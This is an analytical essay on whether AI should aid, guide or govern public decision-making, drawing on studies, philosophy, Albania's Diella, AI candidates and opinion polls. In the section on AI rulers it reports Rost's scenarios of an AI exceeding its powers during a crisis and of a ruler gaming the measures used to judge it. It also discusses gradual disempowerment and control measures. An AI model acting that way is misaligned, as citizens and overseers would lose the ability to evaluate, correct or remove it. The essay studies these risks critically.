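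This poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with its help. They make an exception for chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but spotting fake reviews is a very different task. If a system judged disability claims more accurately than caseworkers, some claimants might be judged wrongly because the decision was left to caseworkers. An agency could still have good reasons to leave it to them, such as giving claimants a hearing, but accuracy would no longer be one of those reasons.

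The experiments may understate what practised users can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same research and found that most studies never told participants whether their answers had been right. Studies that did tended to report better results from people and AI working together, especially when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations without that feedback were associated with worse results. Other differences between the studies may explain this pattern. But the finding is plausible, and it should concern public agencies, because a caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn how the appeal ended.

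### Time saved in the British civil service

Most officials who use AI at work use it for the kind of task that filled Licklider's log. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot with 1,000 licences over roughly the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

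The two evaluations, both published in 2025, measured different things, so they conflict less than the headlines suggested. The 26 minutes were the users' own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade also watched a small number of people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet. Even a real saving of 26 minutes helps the public only if officials spend the time on something useful, and neither evaluation measured whether they did.

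### Helping a group agree on a statement

A more ambitious aid helps citizens work out what they think as a group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a contested public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it in writing, and the system revised it.

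Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. That preference is modest, but an AI that only matched human mediators could still serve far more groups than they can. Participants also kept real authority, because they supplied the opinions and judged the result. But they did not control which drafts they saw, and a government running such a system could tune it to favour statements it liked. A statement that everybody can accept may also be false or unworkable, and the system did not check the facts in people's opinions.

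### Will the role of aid last?

Kulveit and colleagues object in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions may not keep AI as an aid, even if it works well as one. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary incentives, without any AI rebelling or any single dramatic advance.

Their argument starts with institutions replacing people in one role after another as AI becomes cheaper and better at their tasks. Each replacement looks sensible by itself. *AI as Normal Technology* counters that capable AI is not automatically adopted. Most tools that predict criminal risk or child maltreatment still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to test safely. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use radiology as an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that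 AI would outdo radiologists within five years, yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and apparently not because radiologists are better than AI at anything in particular.

AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this reply, because it concerns adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, gives it some support, finding that firms with access to the same system differed widely in when they adopted it and how intensively their workers used it. But past technologies could not help with their own installation, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing view that very capable AI could adapt itself to an organisation and learn on the job. It judges that current figures on adoption and productivity fit either view. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as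 normal technology* (2025) that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself recursively. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual account itself assumes technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

The next step in the argument is that an organisation that waits for human approval is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so competition makes cautious organisations lose ground or give up their caution. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think that requiring a person to approve every action usually ends in rubber-stamping or in losing to a less safe rival. They trust cheaper controls instead, such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. They also argue that carelessness is bad for business. Among developers of self-driving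 cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Where firms did profit from cutting corners, as in meatpacking and mining, regulation eventually made them bear the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular company's product. A benefits agency seems closer to social media than to cars in this respect. A wrongly refused claimant can't go to another agency, and the agency may never hear about the mistake. But the agency also has no rival that could put it out of business for keeping its caseworkers. The pressure on it comes from budgets and backlogs, and ministers can relieve that pressure if they choose to spend more.

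Competition between states is harder to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did, because a country that runs its reactors carelessly mostly harms itself. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and the military is the part of government where the fear of falling behind is strongest.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to pay attention to citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers, and on officials who can refuse an order. If AI does the work, earns the revenue and staffs the offices, citizens may keep their votes but lose much of their leverage over the government. Companies that profit from AI could also press for laws that speed up the change, so that people's loss of economic influence leads to a loss of political influence.

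The better reply to this worry is that people can choose otherwise. Slow adoption is a weak reply, because a slow change can end in the same place as a fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, liability and institutions, and that people have many chances to intervene during the long period between invention and everyday use. They also share some of the worry, ranking concentration of power and democratic backsliding above the risk of runaway AI, though they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The remaining disagreement is about whether institutions that have come to rely on AI will still be able and willing to correct course.

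That ability depends on practical things an agency can check. If experienced caseworkers still decide some disability claims unaided, a minister who loses confidence in the software can return it to an advisory role within weeks. If the agency has dismissed them and nobody remaining knows how to assess a spinal injury against the rules, no one will be able to carry out the minister's order.

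## Why do some people expect, or want, AI to guide or govern?

Some people would welcome AI as more than an aid, but for different reasons. They argue that AI may come to know more than any person, that designers may be able to make it more honest than officials, or that today's politicians may be bad enough that a machine would be an improvement. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and the arguments don't all support the same role for AI.

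### Knowing more than any person

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls the idea speculative but suggests that today's AI already has some of the properties Good described.

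The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea of superintelligence widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes his definition, roughly an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field of interest. He also allowed for a narrower kind. One example is AlphaZero, which is superhuman at Go, chess and shogi but can't be used for anything else. A government might get the narrow kind first, such as a system that forecasts tax revenue better than any economist but can't keep a governing coalition together.

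The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra applied the argument to government in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that AI already beats people at some problems that require strategic reasoning over vast amounts of data, and that few activities require such reasoning more than politics. Politicians have to balance short-term against long-term effects, and they make decisions whose consequences they don't fully understand.

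AI's mathematical results of 2026 make this expectation much harder to dismiss than when Good wrote. But a pension reform, unlike a proof, may take 30 years to check, and people will still disagree about whether its effects were good. A superhuman forecaster could work out the cost of letting bricklayers retire earlier than accountants. Whether bricklayers should retire earlier is partly a question of fairness, and more knowledge would settle it only if such questions have answers that a machine can find.

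Some philosophers think AI could help with those questions too. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral adviser that starts from its user's stated values and works out what they imply, using far more information than any human expert could handle. In a rival design, the adviser asks questions, as Socrates did, to make the user think harder. Both designs leave the user free to ignore the advice. They are difficult to scale up to a country, because millions of users have conflicting values and somebody has to decide whose values the adviser starts from. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge people towards choices that suit the company.

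### More honest than officials

Ozzie Gooen's argument in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* depends more on reliability than on intelligence. Gooen asks how anyone could ensure that a team of 20 people acts with 99.99 per cent integrity, never taking a bribe or deliberately deceiving anyone. Constant monitoring might help, but few leaders would agree to it, whereas designers could build an AI system from the start to be open to constant inspection.

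Gooen also hopes to solve the problem of who oversees the overseers. An AI inspector could read a leader's private messages and report only serious misconduct. Human evaluators would test the inspector without seeing the messages. Governments could then set rising standards of honesty for AI companies, and let them build more powerful systems only as they met each one. The percentages in the essay are targets, and Gooen offers no measurements showing that any system has reached them.

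Gooen considers the objection that giving AI a role in government makes an AI takeover more likely, and replies that a monitoring system needs no executive powers. Requiring both a person and an AI to approve sensitive actions would also make it harder for either to act corruptly alone. Gooen accepts that people might trust such tools too much, and says that their makers must be open about how the tools fail. In the discussion below the essay, Gooen adds that AI should not replace top executives any time soon.

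One reader there objected that policymakers currently need thousands of officials to carry out their decisions, which probably stops some terrible ideas. Gooen doubted that large bureaucracies keep leaders honest, because small organisations often behave better than large ones. Small organisations may be more efficient, but the reader was worried that AI would weaken officials' power to refuse, as Kulveit and colleagues also expect.

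AI has no use for money, so it can't be bribed, but someone could still bribe the people who write its instructions. If an official writes the criteria for a road contract to suit one bidder, a system that applies them consistently will favour that bidder every time. The argument that AI would be more honest than officials therefore works best for systems that many independent people can inspect, and it is a stronger argument for using AI to monitor officials than for using it to replace them.

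### Better than the politicians we have

Some people want AI to govern because they think politicians are bad. This argument requires the least of AI, which only has to be better than the people now in office. Japan's AI Party, a small local party in Tokyo, says that democracy isn't working and promises "fair AI" and politics without ties. Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, used the same reasoning to recommend an AI minister called Diella. According to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, Rama said that Diella never sleeps, needs no pay and has "no personal interests".

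The philosopher Jason Brennan blames voters more than politicians. His *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that voters know so little that restricting political participation would be justified. Such an arrangement is known as epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a superintelligent ruler would take this argument to its logical extreme.

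It is fair to compare AI with actual politicians rather than ideal ones, but replacing politicians with AI is not the only remedy for bad government. Voters can elect somebody else, prosecutors can charge ministers, and agencies can publish every bid for a contract. Somebody would also have to buy and configure an AI system, and a corrupt government is badly placed to do that. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* objects more fundamentally to the ideas that the state is a machine and that Soviet planning failed only because its technology wasn't good enough.

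### A guide or a ruler

A guide gives advice that people may refuse, while a ruler makes decisions that bind them. Sung Jun Han (2025) adds a second distinction, based on whether a system's inputs come from citizens or from elsewhere. Together the two distinctions give four categories. The table illustrates them with examples that are not Han's.

| | People may refuse the output | The output binds people |
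|---|---|---|
| **Democratic** | A system drafts a statement from citizens' opinions, and parliament considers it | A system turns citizens' stated preferences directly into law |
| **Not democratic** | A system trained by a company advises a cabinet | A system awards public contracts by criteria that no citizen had a say in |

Rost reports that Han thinks the most pressing problems arise where the output is binding and the process isn't democratic. The argument from knowledge doesn't require binding output, because a government can benefit from a brilliant adviser while keeping the right to ignore it. Gooen's inspectors don't need to issue binding decisions either. But a corrupt minister will ignore honest advice, so people who find the argument from bad politicians convincing have a reason to want an AI ruler.

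An AI that starts as a guide can also gradually become a ruler. Rost describes three ways this might happen to a superintelligent system with limited powers. Legislatures might keep voting to give it more jobs because it does the first one well. It might exceed its powers in a pandemic or a financial crisis, and people might approve afterwards because the action worked. Or its own job, say energy supply, might depend on transport, housing and trade, so its role might expand into those areas too. This process is hard to guard against because legislatures might have voted for each extension.

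### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund makes the best-known objection to the idea that competence gives people authority. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that this entitles them to give orders. A surgeon who knows that a patient needs an operation still has no right to perform it if the patient is competent to decide and refuses. Estlund thinks political power has to be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

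The surgeon example doesn't fully fit politics, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly bears the consequences alone, while a country can't have one carbon tax for those who accept it and another for those who don't. Somebody's decision has to bind everyone, so some people's objections can't be enough to rule out an authority. Estlund's point still holds, because a binding decision can come from a vote in which every citizen had a say. But opponents of rule by AI have to defend voting as a better source of authority, because people's right to refuse isn't enough on its own.

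Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to AI. On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand its reasoning. A person who takes the dose printed on a medicine bottle does better than one who works it out alone, and the same could be true of a town that let a computer schedule its ambulances. But people have to be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. The town could easily do this by comparing how long patients waited before and after the change.

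Rost argues that this check would fail for a ruler far more intelligent than its subjects. The ruler's policies would change so much at once that nobody could tell how the country would have fared without them. The ruler could also foresee which measures people would use to judge it, and act to score well on them. People could ask for better measures, but perhaps only the ruler would understand whether the new ones captured what mattered.

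Central banks are an example of how people normally control experts they can't fully follow. The banks publish minutes and inflation figures, their governors answer questions in parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are obscure, the other checks still work, because legislators and their economists understand enough to judge the results. Rost expects these checks to fail together under a superintelligent ruler, because they all depend on people being able to judge its performance.

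Rost tests an arrangement that is fairly generous to AI. The system tries to do its job, its powers cover a single field, people can override it, and legislatures must renew its mandate regularly. Rost still finds structural failures on four of the six standards, and thinks institutional design might fix two of them. For instance, several competing AI systems could check one another, and an independent body could enforce the limits on their powers. The other two failures concern public justification and domination. Citizens can't assess reasons they can't follow. And in the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people are unfree if a master could interfere with them at will, even if the master is always kind.

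A sceptic could object that Rost's test is rigged, since a ruler defined as beyond human understanding will fail any requirement to be understood. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them. This reply is only partly convincing. The finding about public justification follows almost directly from the definition, and Rost admits that it would change if the ruler's reasoning were only hidden and better tools could reveal it. The argument about checks failing together is more useful, because it could apply well before superintelligence, wherever a system improves faster than its overseers' ability to evaluate it.

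Robert Dahl argued against rule by "guardians" partly on the grounds that nobody has enough knowledge or virtue for the role. AI could weaken the part about knowledge, and critics of such rule would then need an argument that holds even against a ruler who does know best. Hélène Landemore offers one possible argument, that a diverse group of ordinary people who deliberate together can outperform individual experts. But her argument concerns human experts, and nobody has shown that it also applies to a machine that thinks quite differently.

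### Algocracy and an AI technocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asked what happens if government comes to depend on algorithms that people can't understand. The threat of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, is that people lose the opportunity to take part in public decisions and to understand them, even if the decisions are good. This could happen without anyone handing power to a superintelligence, through the gradual replacement of people that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

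Danaher considers two responses. People could resist and keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms and look for ways to keep people meaningfully involved. Danaher expects neither to succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

Sætra is more hopeful. *A Shallow Defence* supposes that AI has become good enough to form policy, then considers several objections to letting it do so: people are political by nature and need to take part, government without participation isn't legitimate, machines aren't moral beings, and an AI government would be neither transparent nor accountable. Sætra concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, provided that people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. Participation might even improve, because citizens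 could focus on what they want rather than on how to get it.

This answers the objection that an AI technocracy would leave people with no say, but it depends on separating goals from means, which is hard in politics. Suppose citizens choose fewer road deaths and shorter journeys as their goals. The AI then has to decide how many extra minutes of driving are worth one life, and whether to spend money on city junctions or country roads. Citizens could decide these questions too, but each one they decided would leave less for the AI to govern.

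In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal argue that looking only at outcomes misses the procedures that make governance legitimate, and that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They distinguish the governance of AI, in which people make rules for the technology, from governance by AI.

Defenders of rule by AI still need evidence that a system governs better by measures that people chose and can check, not only that it is more intelligent. They also need a protection against arbitrary power that works even if citizens can't outthink the ruler, and a way to remove the system that will still work after the country has come to depend on it. Rost adds that they need a basis for legitimacy other than reasons citizens can follow, and doubts whether one can be found without giving up central democratic commitments.

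If an AI government would save many lives, its opponents, too, have to explain how many of those lives they would give up to keep self-government. They also have to explain why unelected judges and central bankers may make binding decisions while a well-supervised AI may not. They can reply that people are better able to judge and replace human officials than an AI. That is a good answer for a superintelligence, but a much weaker one for a modest system that schedules ambulances or sets parking charges.

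### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has made the boldest claim to have put an AI in office. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, Rama announced it as a member of the new cabinet. He promised that decisions on public tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. He said this would make tenders free of corruption. As announced, Diella would have binding power without a democratic process, the combination that worries Han most.

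A year later, Diella had no clear role in tenders. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, investigated the system and could not establish what it did in procurement. The head of Albania's procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was still in development and staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own.

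The system still mainly helps people use the portal, which is a clerk's work rather than a minister's. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that on 2 November 2026 Rama invited parents and grandparents to speak to Diella, which would help them find a service and fill in the form. Nineteen services were available by voice command. This could be valuable to people who struggle with websites.

In Albania, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the president's decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 without ruling on its merits. In its reasons, published on 9 November, it found that the decrees were addressed to one person and set no general rule it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers.

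According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. Diella, known as the world's first AI minister, is therefore not legally a minister. Using a technology can't create or transfer public power, and responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. For a tender, that would presumably be the authority that awards the contract, whatever Diella recommended.

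Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. A drawback of the majority's reading is that it leaves a government free to advertise an AI minister as long as the title has no legal effect.

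Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for the Information Society, which built and runs Diella. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that they accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, and authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme. The case still illustrates the main weakness in the argument for an incorruptible machine, because the people accused of rigging tenders ran the agency in charge of the system meant to keep tenders honest.

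The actor Anila Bisha, whose image and voice Diella uses, went to court over their use. The German broadcaster DW reports that Bisha says she agreed to let the portal's chatbot use them for a year, and that nobody told her they would be used for the minister.

Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This promise is more modest than the original, and better, because a bidder who can inspect the evaluation doesn't have to believe that the machine is incorruptible.

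### AI candidates and their votes

Elsewhere, people have asked voters to put AI in office, with little success. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI make policy, and campaigned with a picture of a robot. He came last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes. The AI Party grew out of the same movement and has lost most of its contests since. Its "AI Mayor" came 17th of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. But a human candidate from the party won a seat that year on the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan.

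In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in 2024 as "AI Steve", an avatar that talked to voters and collected their views on policy. Endacott would have attended Parliament in person if elected, but AI Steve received 179 votes. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC, and won 327 votes in the primary. OpenAI cut off Miller's access to the ChatGPT service behind VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, which showed that a company could disable the system he planned to govern with.

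Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded by an artists' collective and led by a chatbot called Leader Lars, hoped to run in the 2022 general election but did not get on the ballot. Unusually, Leader Lars was not presented as objective.

These results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI. Small parties and unknown independents usually do badly, and some of these campaigns were partly art or publicity. In Tama, Brighton and Cheyenne, the office would also have gone to a person who could have stopped following the AI once elected, so voters were choosing whether to trust that person's promise to obey it.

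### Government plans in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone further by making AI part of the routine work of government. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that it can track what each law does in practice. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent.

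In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, with AI throughout its public services.

Formally, the cabinet's AI is a guide, because ministers may refuse its advice. But citizens of the Emirates don't elect the cabinet, so only the rulers can refuse the advice, not the people who must obey the resulting laws. Drafting laws also gives the AI some influence. Ministers can reject a bill it writes, but if drafts arrive much faster than before, ministers will have less time to notice what a clause does or which alternatives the AI left out.

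## How many people hold each expectation?

No pollster seems to have asked people to choose between the three expectations, so any estimate of their shares has to come from surveys with similar questions. In the United States, which has the most polling on the subject, about one adult in six expects AI to be better than professionals at writing legislation in ten years, and about one in four expects it to be much worse. The rest expect something in between or aren't sure. Fewer people want AI to make the decisions. Their share was below one in ten in several surveys, but 41 per cent in a 2025 poll of young voters.

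Most of these surveys measure preferences, and only a few measure expectations.

### How good people expect AI to be

The most direct evidence on expectations comes from the polling company YouGov (2026), which questioned 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It asked how capable AI is at 22 tasks compared with people who do them professionally, and how capable it will be in ten years. Each person rated 15 of the tasks, so roughly 750 people rated each one. Three of the tasks are close to the work of government.

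| Task | When | Better than professionals | About equal | Somewhat worse | Much worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing legislation | Now | 12% | 16% | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| Writing legislation | In ten years | 17% | 19% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
| Judging court cases | Now | 10% | 10% | 23% | 34% | 23% |
| Judging court cases | In ten years | 13% | 13% | 21% | 31% | 22% |
| Complex ethical decisions | Now | 10% | 12% | 22% | 36% | 19% |
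| Complex ethical decisions | In ten years | 13% | 12% | 20% | 36% | 19% |

These answers fit the three expectations only loosely. Someone who expects AI to write laws much worse than a professional may think it useless, or may still want it to check a bill's cross-references. Someone who expects it to do better than professionals hasn't said it will judge better than any official, committee or cabinet. Only 5 per cent expected AI to be "much better" at writing legislation in ten years. The 17 per cent is therefore probably an upper limit on how many Americans expect a superhuman guide to lawmaking within that time. People who expect an aid could have chosen anything from "much worse" to "about equal", so their number can't be worked out from this poll.

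Forty-seven per cent of respondents thought AI was already better than professional translators, but respondents overall expected surprisingly little progress over the next decade. The share who thought AI would write better laws in ten years was five points higher than the share who thought it already did. The equivalent difference for judges was three points, which could be chance with samples of this size.

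A similar share of people expressed high expectations in response to an older question. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Thirteen per cent said yes, the same as a year earlier. The share who said no fell from 63 to 54 per cent, and those who stopped saying no seem to have become unsure.

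Other surveys asked whether AI will do good or harm, rather than whether it will be capable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 what effect AI would have on the effectiveness of government services over ten years. Twenty-four per cent expected a positive effect, 31 per cent a negative one and 28 per cent an equal mixture, while 17 per cent weren't sure. Even so, of the 13 areas in the centre's two 2026 surveys, only medical research did better. For jobs, 12 per cent expected a positive effect and 58 per cent a negative one. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February about AI's effect on society over 20 years, and 16 per cent expected it to be positive and 40 per cent negative.

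Someone who expects government services to get worse may be thinking of a system that makes mistakes, or of a ministry that uses a good chatbot as an excuse to close its offices. The question doesn't distinguish between these two concerns.

The best figures on superintelligence come from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, of whom 1,026 replied. Of the respondents, 33.9 per cent expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4 per cent expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people. This is odd if superintelligence includes human-level ability, though a machine could conceivably outthink everyone and still be unable to do some manual jobs. A machine beyond human control is also hardly the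 guide that Gooen or Sætra hope for, so the first figure better measures how many people fear AI's power than how many expect good government from it.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into three groups by whether they expected AI to affect jobs, democracy, living standards and medicine, and whether they expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The largest group, 46.7 per cent, mostly expected benefits. Another 42.2 per cent expected benefits in medicine but also serious harm. The remaining 11.2 per cent expected little benefit or harm from AI. None of this last group thought AI would raise living standards, a third expected medical breakthroughs, and only 8 per cent expected mass unemployment. This is the closest any survey comes to counting the people who think AI is useless in general, although the researchers didn't ask about its use in government.

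### How much authority people would give it

Pew's June 2025 survey has the closest thing to a three-way question, but it is about what people think AI should do rather than what they expect it to do. Pew asked half the sample, 2,505 people, how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Four per cent chose a big role, 23 per cent a small role and 60 per cent no role at all, and 13 per cent weren't sure. A small role might mean giving advice or having full control over something minor, such as parking permits.

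*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers-led survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, about the use of AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision in any of these cases, and between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. For hiring, 34 per cent would let AI assist while a person decided. For parole, the only one of the five that is plainly a government decision, 26 per cent would allow the same.

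In the same survey, 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Some people evidently use these tools and still object to a computer deciding who gets parole.

For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked online panels in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years. One was augmentation, "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", and the other was delegation, "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

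| | AI helping MPs decide | AI deciding instead |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Respondents in both countries preferred AI helping politicians to AI replacing them, but they weren't enthusiastic about either, since every average score was below the midpoint of 3. Almost half the British respondents gave AI help for MPs the lowest score, even though the wording presupposed that it would lead to better decisions. Nearly four in five gave the lowest score to AI making the decisions instead of MPs.

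The averages leave out people without firm views, because Pickering and colleagues analysed only those who answered every relevant question. This removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one. The mention of robots may also have lowered support for delegation, since a voter who could accept a computer setting bus timetables may object to a robot serving as a minister.

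Politicians who use AI openly may lose public support, which gives the British MPs who draft speeches with ChatGPT some reason not to disclose it. Pew asked people to imagine liking a candidate's speech and then finding out that the candidate had used AI to write it. Seventy-one per cent said they would think less favourably of the candidate and 3 per cent more favourably.

People are more comfortable with AI doing administrative work than with AI governing. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administrative work, but less so as decisions became more complex or required more discretion. Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, where 70 per cent would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, compared with 33 per cent for selecting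 juries and 27 per cent for governing the country.

### Why refusing AI doesn't mean thinking it useless

A person may want no AI in government because they think that it is incapable, that it has no right to decide, or that it is too powerful to trust. Only people with the first reason expect AI to be useless, and those with the last expect nearly the opposite.

At least half of the people who told Pew they wanted no AI in governing still thought it could usefully look for benefit fraud, so they can't have refused it because they believed AI was useless for all public work. Pew asked the same 2,505 people both questions. Sixty per cent wanted no AI in governing and 70 per cent wanted at least some in the search for fraud, so at least 30 per cent must have held both views.

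In the Pew survey reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), people who rated AI's risks to society as high gave their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Seventeen per cent were worried about human control, including 9 per cent who mentioned AI taking over. Only 3 per cent mentioned AI's mistakes. Of all US adults, 36 per cent thought AI was a bigger deal than people had made it out to be, and 21 per cent thought it was a smaller one, though this question was about AI in general rather than AI in government.

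Fear of AI's power was still common in 2026. In a poll of 2,051 US adults that September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and more wanted to slow it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests they think AI works.

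Some people also doubt AI's competence. Half of US adults didn't use chatbots in February 2026, and 45 per cent of those non-users told Pew that distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason. More of them, 60 per cent, said they just weren't interested. In the YouGov survey, 64 per cent of people had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. 56 per cent had little or no trust in it to make unbiased ones, which makes it harder to persuade voters that AI would be an incorruptible official.

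The clearest way to test whether people object to AI's legitimacy, rather than its accuracy, is to ask them to assume that it decides more accurately than humans. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, did this in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,103 people in 69 countries. Even under that assumption, 65.8 per cent said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said that it should never set a criminal sentence. Some of them may not have believed the assumption. But at least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with an explanation unrelated to accuracy, that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

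### Evidence from beyond the rich democracies

The Global Dialogues are also the main source here that goes beyond rich democracies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* sums up seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement that AI could make better decisions rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025.

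Another of its reviews, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This may be an error, because 58 per cent is also the figure for trust in chatbots, so 37 per cent is safer to use. The difference could also be real, since people may think less of their councillors than of their national politicians.

When participants in the ninth round were asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them. A further 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding for them, and 49.7 per cent chose to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. So perhaps ten times as many people think AI could make better decisions than their representatives as want AI to decide. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different questions and partly different people,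 but it is still the best evidence that expectations and preferences differ in practice as well as in philosophers' arguments.

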